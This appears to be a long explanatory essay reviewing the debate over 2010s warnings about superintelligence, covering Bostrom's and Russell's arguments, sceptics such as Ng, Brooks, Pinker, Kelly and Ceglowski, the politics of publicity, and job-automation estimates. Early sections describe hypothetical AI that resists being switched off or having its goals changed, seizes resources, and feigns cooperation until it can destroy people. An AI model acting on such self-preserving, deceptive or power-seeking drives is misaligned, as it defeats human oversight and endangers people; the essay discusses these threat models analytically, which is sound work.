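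Answering Mitchell requires a reason to think that builders would get the goals wrong by accident. Bostrom argued that a simple goal, such as calculating pi, is probably easier to build into a machine than human values. He wrote this before engineers trained AI systems on vast amounts of human writing. Such systems can discuss human values fluently, though this does not prove that they will act on them. Russell's point that people cannot state completely what they want depends less on how engineers build the machine. His example was King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that his food did too.

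A machine might do harm while pursuing a harmless goal, because some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. One such aim is staying switched on, as in Russell's example of the off switch, and a machine could have it without fearing death. A machine that calculates pi also has a reason to acquire more computers and to stop people from changing its goal, since both would let it calculate more digits. Even a modest goal might not limit a machine's use of resources. A machine told to make 32 paperclips could make them and then use more and more resources to check its count, as long as its goal gave it no reason to conserve them.

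Bostrom attached conditions to this. A machine with powerful rivals, or without easy ways to gather resources, might find that expanding was not worth it. It might even change its own goals so that others would trust it to keep a bargain. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* challenges the reasoning at an earlier step, arguing that it needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. For example, one more computer might raise the chance of finishing a calculation by a billionth. It is not obvious that so small a gain gives the machine a reason to take the computer from its owner.

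If Bostrom is right, a machine's good behaviour is poor evidence that it is safe. He describes a machine that cooperates with people, and so looks helpful, for as long as cooperation yields more digits of pi, but turns on them once it expects to get more digits by destroying them.

The claim that making AI safe may take longer than making it capable has the least support, because nobody knows how long either would take. Its defenders can at least point to researchers' priorities. Seth Baum, who directs the think tank Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, wrote in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017) that the field concentrated on making AI more capable, with little regard to its effects on society. Engineers in other fields have often learned safety from accidents. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, reports the pessimists'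 answer that people cannot learn this way if the first failure may be fatal.

Many AI failures would not be fatal to humanity. Baum (2016) compared a military drone that kills civilians along with terrorists to a share-trading superintelligence that physically attacks people. In both cases a machine designed for one purpose does harm as a side effect, so researchers can study the problem on machines that already exist. This weakens the claim that trial and error is useless, and it strengthens the case for starting early because there is already useful work to do. It is unknown how well lessons from a drone would apply to a superintelligence.

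### The message from the aliens

In their 2014 article, Hawking and his co-authors illustrated the point about timing with an analogy. If a superior alien civilisation sent a message saying it would arrive in a few decades, they asked, would people just tell the aliens to call when they got here and promise to leave the lights on? They thought people were treating AI in more or less this way.

The comparison shows that when to start preparing depends on how long preparation takes as well as how far off the arrival is. If the aliens were due in 30 years and preparation took 40, people would already be ten years late when the message came. If preparation took five years, they could wait 25 years before starting. Someone who thinks AI safety will be quick to solve can therefore accept the comparison and still put off the work.

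Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* advises policymakers and researchers to spend most of their time on more urgent risks for now, and predicts that measures against existential risk will become necessary as AI approaches human-level ability. This plan works only if people can tell how close AI is to that level.

MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* replies to Oren Etzioni's complaints about news coverage of long-term risks. It uses nuclear physics to show how badly experts can misjudge future technology. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Within a day or so Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and the first atomic bombs fell twelve years later. But this is only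 one case, and people remember it because Rutherford was so wrong. Experts have also erred in the other direction, as Good did when he expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

The alien story also assumes that superintelligence is certain to arrive, which sceptics deny. The aliens have announced that they are coming, whereas the arrival of superintelligence in "a few decades" was a forecast. Unlike the aliens, superintelligence will arrive only if people build it, and the psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer was "don't build one."

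Swoboda and colleagues examine a longer version of Pinker's reply. In this version, before a superintelligence could kill everyone, people would have to build it, lose control of the energy and computer chips it runs on, and perhaps give it access to weapons, and they could refuse at each point. Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off.

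Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, answer that a superintelligence would be so good at planning and persuasion that people could not rely on stopping it once they had built it. This follows almost directly from the definition of superintelligence, so the argument is much weaker for a machine only slightly cleverer than people. Refusing to build a superintelligence looks more promising. But people are unlikely to refuse unless someone first convinces them of the danger, so Pinker's advice is itself a reason to warn them early.

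### How unlikely a disaster must be before people may ignore it

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks that a reader who finds each step plausible but the whole chain very unlikely still doesn't have enough reason to dismiss it. His *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) states a principle from safety engineering: the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Price was replying to a *Nature* editorial that had called talk of existential risk "fearmongering", but the principle applies equally to the warnings of 2014.

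Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after its launch in January 1986, killing seven people. The day before, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied seals for the booster rockets, had argued for hours that it was too cold to launch. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management said it aimed for a disaster risk of 1 in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100.

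Price suggests the rate of serious airline accidents as a very crude upper limit on the risk that people should accept from an AI that could kill everyone. There are about 100,000 commercial flights a day, so if about three a year have serious accidents, the rate is roughly one in ten million.

One way to apply the principle is to calculate an expected loss by multiplying the probability of a disaster by the number of people it would kill. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, about as many as died in the Second World War. The figure is not a forecast, since in this example either nobody dies or everybody does, but it lets readers compare the risk with a certain loss of that size. It leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

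The table uses the same method to calculate whether research would be worth its cost, assuming that $10 million, the amount Musk gave in 2015, would reduce the risk by a tenth.

| Chance of killing 8 billion people | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved by the research | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 8 million | $1.25 |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | 80 | $125,000 |
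| 1 in a trillion | 0.008 | 0.0008 | $12.5 billion |

If the probability is 1 in 100, the research is very cheap per life saved. At Price's airline figure, it still costs far less per life than the several million dollars American regulators are willing to spend to prevent a death. The case for research would therefore hold even if the 1% were 100,000 times too high, but it would fail at one in a trillion.

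An obvious objection is that these probabilities are invented. The airline figure comes from counting accidents, but nobody has built a superintelligence, so there are no accidents to count. The assumption that $10 million would remove a tenth of the risk is also a guess.

Price answers that if the possible error is extinction, the burden of proof falls on the person who wants to set the danger aside. That person has to show that it is extremely unlikely, allowing for the chance of being wrong. Hospitals similarly treat many false alarms as possible heart attacks because missing a real one is so much worse, and courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. Refusing to estimate the chance of extinction does not remove this burden, because ignoring the danger makes sense only if the chance is tiny. Swoboda and colleagues note that Hinton and LeCun assess the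 risk so differently that at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. Given that disagreement, it is hard to see how anyone could be sure that the chance is below one in ten million.

An estimate based on judgement can also be better than none. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions and two ended in the loss of the crew, so the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was far closer than the managers' figure. But those engineers had a working machine to examine. Price's answer is a good reply to people who confidently dismiss the danger, but it does not make 1% a measurement. His airline comparison is also incomplete, because it gives a risk per flight and nothing in AI development clearly corresponds to a flight. The unit matters because a risk that is acceptable once may not be acceptable when repeated every day for thirty years.

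Another objection is that tiny probabilities of vast harm would justify anything. Suppose a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to kill a trillion people by magic if you refuse. You think the chance that he can is minuscule, but he can threaten more people until the expected loss exceeds the value of your wallet. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, and most people agree that you should keep the wallet.

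The people who issued the warnings could reply, fairly convincingly, that they were not talking about minuscule chances. Musk said "increasingly probable", and AI researchers who answered surveys tended to give percentages. Price also asks for less than the stranger does, since he only wants people to keep an eye on the danger and take it seriously. This second point works as a defence of research grants, but it would be a much weaker defence of a demanding remedy such as a worldwide ban on AI.

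Caution may also carry a small chance of vast harm. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, a summary of a paper by Baum, points out that false beliefs could lead people to build the wrong superintelligence, or to miss building a good one that would have prevented some other catastrophe. A calculation that counts only the harm from building the wrong one will always favour caution. A public warning could also make disaster more likely if it started an arms race, so someone who uses Price's principle to justify research cannot assume that it justifies publicity too.

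### Whether to tell the public

Governments and donors can pay for research on a danger without alarming the public. The Future of Life Institute kept reporters out of its meeting in Puerto Rico. The five-step argument is a reason to hold a meeting like that, but speaking to newspapers requires a separate reason.

One reason to warn the public early was to raise money, since donors rarely fund work on a problem they have never heard of. Musk gave his $10 million less than six months after he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter.

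Publicity could also make the subject respectable. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites an argument that climate scientists systematically understate risks to avoid seeming alarmist. AI researchers may do the same, and it is probably easier to raise the subject at work after Hawking has raised it on the BBC. The blog Cold Takes argues that very few people understand the important ideas about AI, partly because the subject feels too "weird" to bring up in ordinary conversation, so a little more awareness could build on itself.

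Supporters of regulation had another reason to warn the public early. Baum wrote in 2016 that governments had little capacity to make good AI policy, because they had weak links with computer scientists and could not match company salaries. Politicians are unlikely to fix this if no voter has mentioned the danger. Price adds that NASA at least had people whose job was to weigh the engineers' advice, even though they did it badly. No institution had that job for AI, so he thinks the responsibility fell on everyone who could influence the discussion, including scientific journals.

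Baum took superintelligence seriously but worried about how people talked about it. He reported that many AI researchers, the people whose cooperation mattered most, had reacted poorly to the attention it received. Outside pressure can backfire, and his example is a ban on burning the American flag, which some people think would lead to more flag burning in protest.

Researchers also feared another AI winter, a period when disappointment reduces interest in AI and funding for it. Baum quotes the computer scientist Peter Bentley, who expected large claims to bring publicity, investment and regulation, then disappointment and the loss of that investment. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records similar fears that hype would lead to a recession in research. Researchers could have this fear whether or not they thought superintelligence was dangerous.

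Baum's paper on misinformation, collected in *AI and the Singularity* (2018), gives another reason for care. A false story often keeps influencing people after they have accepted a correction, so it is better to prevent the story from spreading. He quotes an expert worried about superintelligence who complained that journalists' pictures of the Terminator annoyed people on all sides. If Baum is right, someone who read in January 2015 that scientists had pledged to rein in AI research may have kept part of that impression for years. His evidence comes mostly from studies of other subjects, such as climate change, so the strength of the effect for AI is uncertain.

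Baum also worried that AI could become a partisan issue. The US Congress finds it much harder to pass laws on issues once they become partisan, so he advised people to present AI as a question for everyone. He was encouraged that two early bills on AI, in 2017 and 2018, had sponsors from both parties. *ARCHES* likewise warns that the quality of discussion could fall if existential risk from AI became politicised.

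The fear of a race is harder to assess. A warning that superintelligence would be immensely powerful also gives governments and companies a reason to want it first. Bostrom had studied the harms that can come from spreading true information, which he called information hazards, and he still published his book. But *ARCHES* points out that researchers would find it harder to work together on existential safety if they came to see knowledge about it as too dangerous to share.

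Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of existential risk had increased investment in AI, and thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for the boom of the 2020s. The earlier warnings may still have encouraged a race. Putin's remark in 2017 shows that he already saw AI as a prize, but it does not show where he got the idea.

Baum favored speaking to AI researchers about safety through messengers they respected, with messages that acknowledged the value of their work. He also wanted funding and conference slots that would make safety an attractive subject. The open letter of January 2015 fits this advice well. Musk's warning that AI was "summoning the demon" went against it, but reached many people who would never have read the letter.

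## The case that the warnings were premature and did harm

Many of the people who objected to the warnings built AI systems for a living, and most of the others were writers who followed technology closely. Their reasons differed. Some thought superintelligence was impossible or harmless, while others thought it was too far away to warn the public about. Several were more worried that frightened politicians and funders might damage a useful field of research.

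### Overpopulation on Mars

In early 2015 Andrew Ng, a member of the AAAI's 2009 panel and then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, told a journalist that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. As quoted in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he imagined people dying of pollution on a crowded Mars hundreds of years from now, and someone asking how he could not care about them. He answered that working on their problem today would not be productive. He said AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that was too far away for him to know what to do about it.

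Ng gave a technical reason in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, an answer on Quora. Almost all the value of deep learning still came from supervised learning, in which people give a program many examples with the right answers attached. A program that learns to spot spam this way has no obvious route to superintelligence. Fortune (2016) reported that Ng had no objection to committees on the dangers of superintelligence but did not want to sit on one. He thought mass unemployment was a more likely worst case, according to InformationWeek's *Artificial Intelligence Will Put Us Out Of Work* (2015).

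Ng's comparison combines a forecast with a claim about research. From 2026, the forecast looks much too long. But even if superintelligence had been only twenty years away, he could still have been right that nobody in 2015 knew enough about it to do useful work. The computer scientist Michael Littman made this point better. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes him as saying that designing specific safeguards was like "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars." An inventor in 1800 who wanted to protect motorists would not have known how fast cars would go, or that drivers would sit behind a steering wheel. Littman thought it was fine to raise awareness in general terms, so he was objecting to some of the research more than to the warnings.

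Stuart Russell replied to the Mars comparison that nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies were already spending heavily to make AI more capable. He thought a fairer comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

Russell's reply works well against Ng's forecast but less well against Littman, because anyone planning a trip to Mars already knows that people need air. Yampolskiy (2021) answers in *AI Risk Skepticism*, an earlier survey of the objections, that researchers, himself included, had already published a good deal of work on AI safety. But that work may not apply to the machines that engineers eventually build. A better answer is that some problems do not depend on the details of the machine. Wiener, for example, described the danger of a badly stated goal in 1960, after seeing nothing more advanced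 than a checkers program.

Some AI safety researchers held a milder version of Ng's view. In 2019 one of them, Rohin Shah, put the chance that things would go well by default at about 90%. He expected AI systems to fail in smaller ways before they failed in ways that could kill everyone, and people to learn from the smaller failures. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that even a gradual change might take only ten or twenty years. Shah's figure also leaves a 10% chance that things do not go well. If a hundredth of that were the chance of extinction, the risk of extinction would be 0.1%, which is 10,000 times Price's airline figure.

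### Doing one thing well

Rodney Brooks directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory until 2007 and co-founded a company that sells robot vacuums. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), he argued that people who see a machine do one thing well assume it has all the abilities of a person who can do that thing.

A chess champion can explain why certain kinds of move are good and can teach a beginner. A chess program of the time searched through possible moves and could justify its choice only by showing that the opponent would have worse options afterwards. It had no concept of a game. Brooks's other example was a program that correctly labelled a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. The program could not locate the baby in the picture and had no model of how a baby's eyes and feet fit together, so it might also label a collage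 of baby parts as a baby. It also could not tell a robot where to hold a bottle for the baby.

Brooks blamed words such as "intelligence", which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had called suitcase words because people pack so many meanings into them. Someone who hears that machines are becoming more intelligent may think that progress in labelling photographs is also progress in looking after babies. Brooks compared this to seeing more efficient car engines and concluding that warp drives would soon arrive. He wrote that fears of runaway AI were "not even remotely well grounded".

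Brooks (2017), in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, extended the argument to forecasts about jobs. He cited a prediction that robots would soon replace nearly all the workers in certain outdoor and maintenance jobs, and pointed out that no robots were then doing those jobs and that there had been no realistic demonstrations. In an excerpt published in Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017), he also counted an AI with alien values that tries to destroy people among the "things that are not going to happen".

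Brooks was right that people overrate machines in this way, and Musk's use of AlphaGo is a fair example. But a machine can be dangerous without understanding what it is doing. Wiener's war-game machine could start a nuclear war without understanding war, and a program that was very good at breaking into computers would be dangerous even if it could not do everyday human tasks. Brooks's argument is stronger against the idea of a machine that takes over the world, because such a machine would need many abilities at once.

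His argument also depends on what machines could do when he made it. Within a few years programs could outline the baby in the photograph, and chatbots can now explain a chess move, though not always correctly. Brooks recalled in 2015 that many researchers had wrongly thought backpropagation, the training method behind deep learning, had no future. He added that nobody knew how long the next advance would take, which is hard to reconcile with his certainty that the fears were baseless.

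### Machines with no wish to rule

In a short 2015 essay, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that people who feared an AI takeover were projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He described intelligence as the ability to find means to a goal, and said the goal has to come from somewhere else. In his view, people often want to dominate one another because they evolved by natural selection, which is competitive. Machines are designed by engineers, so they would have no such desire unless somebody put it there. Pinker found it telling that forecasters rarely imagined AI developing along female lines, able to solve problems but with no wish to kill or rule.

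Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, made a similar argument, which Yampolskiy quotes. LeCun mocked the idea of a robot that destroys everything in its path to fetch someone coffee. He argued that its builders would have to be brilliant enough to make such an effective machine, yet too stupid to include obvious safeguards. Yampolskiy also reports the writer Alexander Kruel's argument that the market would weed out bad designs, because customers prefer products that understand what they mean.

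Pinker and Bostrom agree that a machine's goals do not follow from its intelligence, though Bostrom concluded that a clever machine need not be kind and Pinker that it need not be cruel. But if Bostrom is right about instrumental convergence, LeCun's robot would have a reason to resist being switched off even if it had no wish to dominate. Pinker's charge of projection is therefore fair against newspapers that printed pictures of the Terminator, and perhaps against Musk's talk of a demon, but it does not answer the argument that Bostrom and Russell made.

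LeCun's point about competent builders is harder to answer. Yampolskiy replies that most software is badly made, and that its makers routinely require users to agree to terms that disclaim all responsibility. Customers would reject a coffee robot that knocked people over, but they could not reject one that misbehaved only in situations nobody had tested. Yampolskiy's favourite reply, which he calls perhaps undeniable, is that someone might build a harmful AI on purpose. This danger is real, but it doesn't refute Pinker, because the will to dominate would belong to a person.

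### Loudness, cats and cults

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objected to the word "superintelligence" itself. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) complained that technical people, including Bostrom, draw intelligence as a single line from a small animal to a genius, as if it were loudness in decibels, which makes it easy to imagine turning it up. Kelly thought there were many kinds of thinking. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person can do. He concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.

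But superintelligence does not require a single scale. Sports fans have no agreed measure of overall athletic ability, yet they can see that someone who wins all ten events of a decathlon is a better athlete than the other competitors. A machine that far outdid the best people in practically every field would still be a superintelligence, even if its intelligence had no single score. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, found Kelly's case unconvincing.

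Kelly's argument is better as a prediction that machines will improve unevenly. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a later philosophy paper, supports this prediction. It defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment, and argues that any attempt to reduce this ability to one number will be arbitrary. It predicts that AI will combine superhuman ability in some fields with errors that few people would make. This makes machines less likely to overtake people in everything at once. Such unevenness is not entirely reassuring, though, because a system that does one task brilliantly and makes absurd mistakes on the next is hard to test.

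Kelly listed four more objections on his site, The Technium. He argued that people do not have general-purpose minds and neither will AIs, that cost will limit the imitation of human thought in other materials, that the dimensions of intelligence are not infinite, and that intelligence is only one factor in progress. The last is his best argument against an intelligence explosion. Even a clever chemist has to wait for a reaction to finish, and a drug trial takes years because diseases take years to develop. Such delays would slow an explosion, but they would not make a superintelligence safe once it existed. A limit on intelligence would help only if it were close to the human level, which is also Yampolskiy's reply to people who say that self-improvement must stop somewhere.

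Kelly thought the belief in a superhuman takeover was close to a religion. The programmer Maciej Ceglowski had developed this idea in a talk in Zagreb on 29 October 2016, published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016). He said you can judge a persuasive argument about something strange by examining the argument, which he called the inside view, or by looking at the people making it, which he called the outside view. You would take the outside view if visitors in robes came to your door with an excellent case for joining their commune.

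From the outside, Ceglowski saw very clever people who could out-argue almost anyone and expected either doom or paradise. In a passage reprinted by (Roughly) Daily (2023), he asked whether they were right or whether clever minds were especially vulnerable to "religious conversion about AI risk". In *Superintelligence*, he also called AI risk "string theory for programmers" (quoted by Nielsen, 2022), because it was fun to think about and nobody could test it by experiment.

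Ceglowski also offered inside arguments, most of them jokes with a serious point. He argued that Einstein's genius would not have helped him much in getting an unwilling cat into its carrier. Ceglowski's cleverest roommate lay around playing computer games, which suggests that a superintelligence might not bother to conquer anything. Yampolskiy lists these arguments by nickname and dismisses them as too weak to describe, which does little to answer them. A better answer is that people do get cats into carriers, and also decide where cats live and whether they breed. They can do this mainly because they are cleverer than cats.

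The outside view is useful for someone without the time or training to check an argument, but it cannot show whether the argument is right. In Ceglowski's own opening story, someone asked in 1945 whether the first atomic bomb test might set the atmosphere on fire. The question would have sounded mad to an outsider, but physicists took it seriously and answered it by calculation. AI researchers had no comparable calculation in 2016, so neither side could settle the argument that way.

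Ceglowski also thought the belief did harm. In a passage quoted by Boing Boing (2016), he wrote that California had the highest poverty rate in the United States and that his rich industry did nothing about it. He argued that people who believed trillions of future lives depended on AI could not rationally work on malaria or war instead. This is a fair criticism of anyone who reasons that way, but most of the public warnings asked for much less, and spending a few million dollars on research would not have forced anyone to stop working on malaria.

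### Fear of another winter

AI had already been through two winters. The British government cut AI funding after a critical 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill. In the late 1980s the market collapsed for expert systems, which were programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. Both times, researchers had promised more than they could deliver. Researchers such as Peter Bentley feared that talk of superintelligence would bring regulation and then a third winter.

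Yampolskiy lists these fears under "Keep it Quiet". He reports that after he and a co-author published a paper on how someone might build a malevolent AI, senior researchers contacted them, worried about its effect on funding. He suspects self-interest, and compares the industry to tobacco companies that denied the harm of smoking. Researchers who depended on AI grants certainly had a motive to play down the danger, but that doesn't refute their argument, and safety researchers also need grants.

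In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that campaigns for faster adoption of new technology, gave its 2015 Luddite Award to the scientists and celebrities who had warned of an AI apocalypse. The award is named after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. The foundation chose the nominees, and the public voted online.

Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, said Musk and Hawking were not Luddites themselves but had demonised AI in the popular imagination. He believed that AI would raise productivity and wages, and that talk of doomsday would frighten policymakers and the public into withdrawing support for research. He therefore wanted AI development to go faster.

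The award was a poor fit for the open letter of January 2015, which had asked for more research. Musk had paid for some of that research and also backed a new AI laboratory that year. The award better suited his remark about the demon, which gave frightened readers no reason to fund anything.

No AI winter followed. Swoboda and colleagues cite a report that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion. Nine years of warnings evidently did not deter investors. A crash could still come, and Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, calls the current enthusiasm the craziest he has seen in fifty years in the field. But if investors lose their money, the cause is more likely to be companies that promised too much than the warnings.

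### Zuckerberg and Musk

On 23 July 2017, eight days after Musk spoke to the governors, a viewer asked Mark Zuckerberg about Musk's warnings during a live video. Zuckerberg said he was optimistic, and that people who drummed up doomsday scenarios were negative and in some ways "pretty irresponsible". He expected AI to diagnose diseases and make driving safer in the next five to ten years. He agreed that builders should be careful about what they built, but said he could not understand people who wanted to slow AI down. Two days later Musk wrote on Twitter that he had discussed this with Zuckerberg, and that "his understanding of the subject is limited."

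Musk and Zuckerberg were talking about different kinds of AI, though newspapers treated their dispute as a quarrel about whether AI was dangerous. Zuckerberg's examples were all products that he expected within ten years, while Musk was worried about something much more capable. They disagreed most clearly about when governments should act. Musk wanted rules before any harm occurred. Zuckerberg had earlier said that nobody rushed to make rules for aeroplanes before working out how they would fly. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote this remark and answer that AI, unlike the aeroplane before its first flight, is already in use.

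Musk and Zuckerberg also disagreed about how much harm waiting would do. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year. If driverless cars would eventually save 600,000 of them annually, a one-year delay caused by strict rules on AI would still save more lives than it lost, on average, provided it reduced the chance of AI killing 8 billion people by more than about 1 in 13,000. Musk probably thought it would and Zuckerberg probably did not, but neither gave a figure or asked whether governments could regulate work on superintelligence without delaying the cars. If they could, Zuckerberg's examples were no reason to oppose such regulation.

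### Denying the danger or the urgency

A sceptic can deny that superintelligence would be dangerous, or accept the danger but deny that anyone needs to act on it yet. Yampolskiy's survey separates objections about priorities, such as "Too Far", from technical ones, such as the claim that superintelligence is impossible or that a machine will have no drives unless someone programs them in. His labels are useful, but he is not neutral. He compares some sceptics to climate change deniers, though he concedes that there is weaker evidence of danger from future machines, which nobody can test.

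Ng and Littman deny the urgency, while Pinker and Kelly deny the danger. Brooks denied the urgency in 2015, when he wrote about the next few decades, and the danger in 2017, when he wrote about things that would not happen. Atkinson complains about the effects of publicity, and he could be right even if superintelligence would kill everyone. Ceglowski mainly attacks people's reasons for believing in the danger, which could be real even if those reasons are bad.

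Michael Shermer, who founded the Skeptics Society, argued that every doomsday scenario is a long chain of ifs, and that the disaster doesn't happen if any one of them fails. This argument applies to almost any disaster, and how reassuring it is depends on how likely each step is. If a scenario has five steps and each has a 10% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of disaster is 1 in 100,000. If each has a 70% chance, it is about 17%. Several different chains may also lead to the same disaster.

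Swoboda and colleagues set out some popular arguments as premises and conclusions, including the argument from human frailty. According to this argument, AI can threaten humanity only through human failings, such as careless design or reckless use, and people already have good reasons to reduce those failings, so they have little need for separate work on superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reply that several research groups could each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous when someone combined their results. A defender could call that combination a human failing too, but then every accident would count as one and the argument would become trivial. People would also need to study the extreme scenarios to find out which failings mattered most.

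The argument that people could stop a superintelligence at various checkpoints addresses the danger itself. One version, by Blake Richards and colleagues in 2023, adds that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity because it would need people to supply its energy and computer chips, much as people need plants for oxygen. In 1863, Butler had expected machines to keep people for the same reason. That need would protect people only until machines could run the economy themselves. The critics' complaint that the warnings distracted from present harms is also about priorities, and it needs separate evidence.

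Ceglowski made his argument in 2016, Kelly made his in 2017, and Pinker repeated his in a 2018 book. All three were writing before chatbots could discuss almost any subject, and they may have changed their views by 2026. Eric Schmidt, who had asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't just turn the computers off, was calling AI an existential risk by 2023, though he worried more about malicious people than about a superintelligence. Ng is still a sceptic, but has a newer argument. In February 2025 he wrote in his newsletter that people should talk about "responsible AI" instead of "AI safety", because whether a technology does harm depends on how people apply it. Unlike his Mars comparison, this argument does not depend on superintelligence being far away.

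Brooks has done the most to make his scepticism checkable. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about AI, robots and other technologies, and he has scored them every year since. In his 2026 scorecard he notes that he correctly predicted a new "next big thing" in AI between 2023 and 2027, but admits he had no idea it would be large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT. He maintains that these models have learned which words are likely to come next, not facts about the world. When he asked ChatGPT for help with programming, it gave him commands that did not exist. He also reports that specialised coding assistants have made real progress since then.

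Brooks's distinction between performance and competence has held up best for robots. A nine-year-old can carry a parcel up unfamiliar steps and leave it inside the front door, but Brooks says nobody has demonstrated a robot that can. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, an update from the summer of 2026, he keeps his forecast that no robot before 2050 will understand people as well as a six-year-old does. This is evidence against robots soon taking over the world's physical work, but weaker evidence against a dangerous AI without a body, which could act through the internet and, as Yampolskiy points out, pay people to do physical tasks.

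## The case that jobs, weapons and discrimination deserved the attention

Many people who worried about AI in the 2010s expected machines to take jobs, armies to buy weapons that choose their own targets, or software to treat black people and women unfairly. They were not thinking about superintelligence, and some thought Hawking's and Musk's warnings about it were drawing attention away from the problems they expected.

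Newspapers covered fears of job losses before they covered warnings about superintelligence. In September 2013, seven months before Hawking and his co-authors published their article, two Oxford researchers estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation.

### How 47% became 9%

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Frey and Michael Osborne studied 702 occupations using O*NET, a US government database that describes the work people do in each occupation. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they picked the 70 occupations they felt surest about and labelled each one 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if it could not.

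To judge the other 632 occupations, Frey and Osborne identified three kinds of work that engineers still found hard to automate: handling objects in cluttered places, creative work, and dealing with people. Nine O*NET ratings measure these, including finger dexterity, originality and negotiation. Frey and Osborne fitted a statistical model to the ratings and the labels, and used it to calculate a score *f* for every occupation. The formula 1/(1 + e^−f) converts the score into a probability of automation, so a score of 0 means 50% and about 0.85 means 70%. They classed occupations above 70% as high risk, and found that 47% of workers were in high-risk occupations, 19% in medium-risk ones and 33% in low-risk ones.

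Frey and Osborne tested the program by training it on half of the labelled occupations and testing it on the other half, and they repeated this a hundred times. Given one occupation they had labelled automatable and one they had not, it ranked the two correctly about 89% of the time. This shows that they had applied their labels consistently, but not that the labels were right, which nobody could know until machines had taken the jobs. They did not forecast how many jobs would disappear, and wrote only that the high-risk ones were potentially automatable over "perhaps a decade or two".

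Frey and Osborne treated each occupation as something a machine either can or cannot do. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that people with the same job title do different tasks. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping and accounting clerks a 98% chance of automation, but only 24% of these clerks did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. They gave shop assistants a 92% chance, but only 4% worked with neither.

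Arntz and colleagues therefore used an international survey in which workers reported their own tasks. The survey gave only broad occupational codes, so each American worker matched several of Frey and Osborne's probabilities. The economists estimated how these probabilities depended on workers' tasks and other characteristics, put more weight on the matches that best fitted each worker, and repeated both steps until the weights settled. This produced a probability of automation for each person rather than each occupation. Only 9% of American workers had a probability of 70% or more. The average share across 21 rich countries was also 9%, with a range from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

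The lower figure is more believable, but Arntz and colleagues built it from Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so it is not an independent estimate of what machines can do. Part of the drop may also be statistical, because a regression usually predicts values closer to the average than the ones it started with, which leaves fewer people above a cutoff of 70%. A later OECD study, summarised by the Center for Jobs, put 14% of jobs in 32 countries above that cutoff and another 32% between 50% and 70%.

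None of these percentages is a forecast of unemployment. If a machine could do 80% of every bookkeeper's work, a firm might keep all its bookkeepers and give them other things to do, or it might dismiss four out of five. In the second case most of the jobs disappear, although none of them is fully automatable. Arntz and colleagues expected firms to adopt new machines slowly, workers to switch tasks, and new demand to create other jobs. They concluded that automation was unlikely to destroy large numbers of jobs, but that workers with few qualifications would suffer most.

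### One process in two stages

Answering Reddit users in 2015, Gates described job losses and superintelligence as two stages of one process, as Vinge had in 1993. Musk told the governors about both in 2017. Hawking wrote in *The Guardian* in December 2016 that AI was likely to extend the destruction of jobs deep into the middle classes.

Frey and Osborne knew Bostrom and several of his Oxford colleagues, and thanked them for their suggestions. According to Pueyo, writers on superintelligence simply extrapolated Frey and Osborne's estimate to mass unemployment. Bostrom was not very worried about the poverty this might cause, because he thought the economy would grow so much that even a tiny share of it would be a fortune.

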